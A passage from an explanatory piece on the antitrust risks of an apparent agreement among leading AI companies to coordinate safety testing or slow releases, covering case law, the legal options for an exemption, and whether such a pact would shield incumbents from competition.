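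The companies have good answers to parts of the subscribers' case. Praising a rival's idea in public does not commit anyone to carry it out, and careful companies ask about the law before they act. The subscribers would also struggle to estimate the value of improvements that never arrived. The weeks of private work are a greater legal risk, because outsiders don't know what the companies discussed. Discovery could show whether they exchanged safety research or agreed on release dates.

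If companies agreed to delay a release, their good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, holding that a group cannot defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. An agreement on how to test is easier to defend than an agreement on when to release, because testing standards can help buyers compare products and need not reduce supply. Judge Greene made a similar distinction in the NAB case when he declined to condemn every advertising rule without a trial.

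Government encouragement would not solve the problem by itself. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity for a price-raising scheme merely because officials had known about it and tacitly approved. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but this does not stop private plaintiffs. Some options are safer:

- Congress or an agency could impose the same testing rule on every developer, so that no agreement was necessary.
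- Congress could pass a narrow, temporary exemption, as it did in 1990 for television networks' standards on violence.
- Officials could approve and supervise a specific agreement under a statute that provides a defence. They did this during the pandemic in 2020, when the Defense Production Act let companies coordinate medical supplies.

The companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for something broader, an exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

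It is reasonable to suspect that an agreement to slow AI development would protect the leading companies, but it would not do so automatically. If only the four largest companies slowed down, smaller and foreign rivals would catch up. The agreement would shield the four from competition if it also bound newcomers, or if it let the four share research that others could not see. An antitrust exemption could cover joint safety tests and release conditions, exclude prices and customers, expire after a year or two, and give officials the right to attend every meeting. Even then, it would protect the companies only from American law, and the European Commission enforces its own rules against agreements between competitors.
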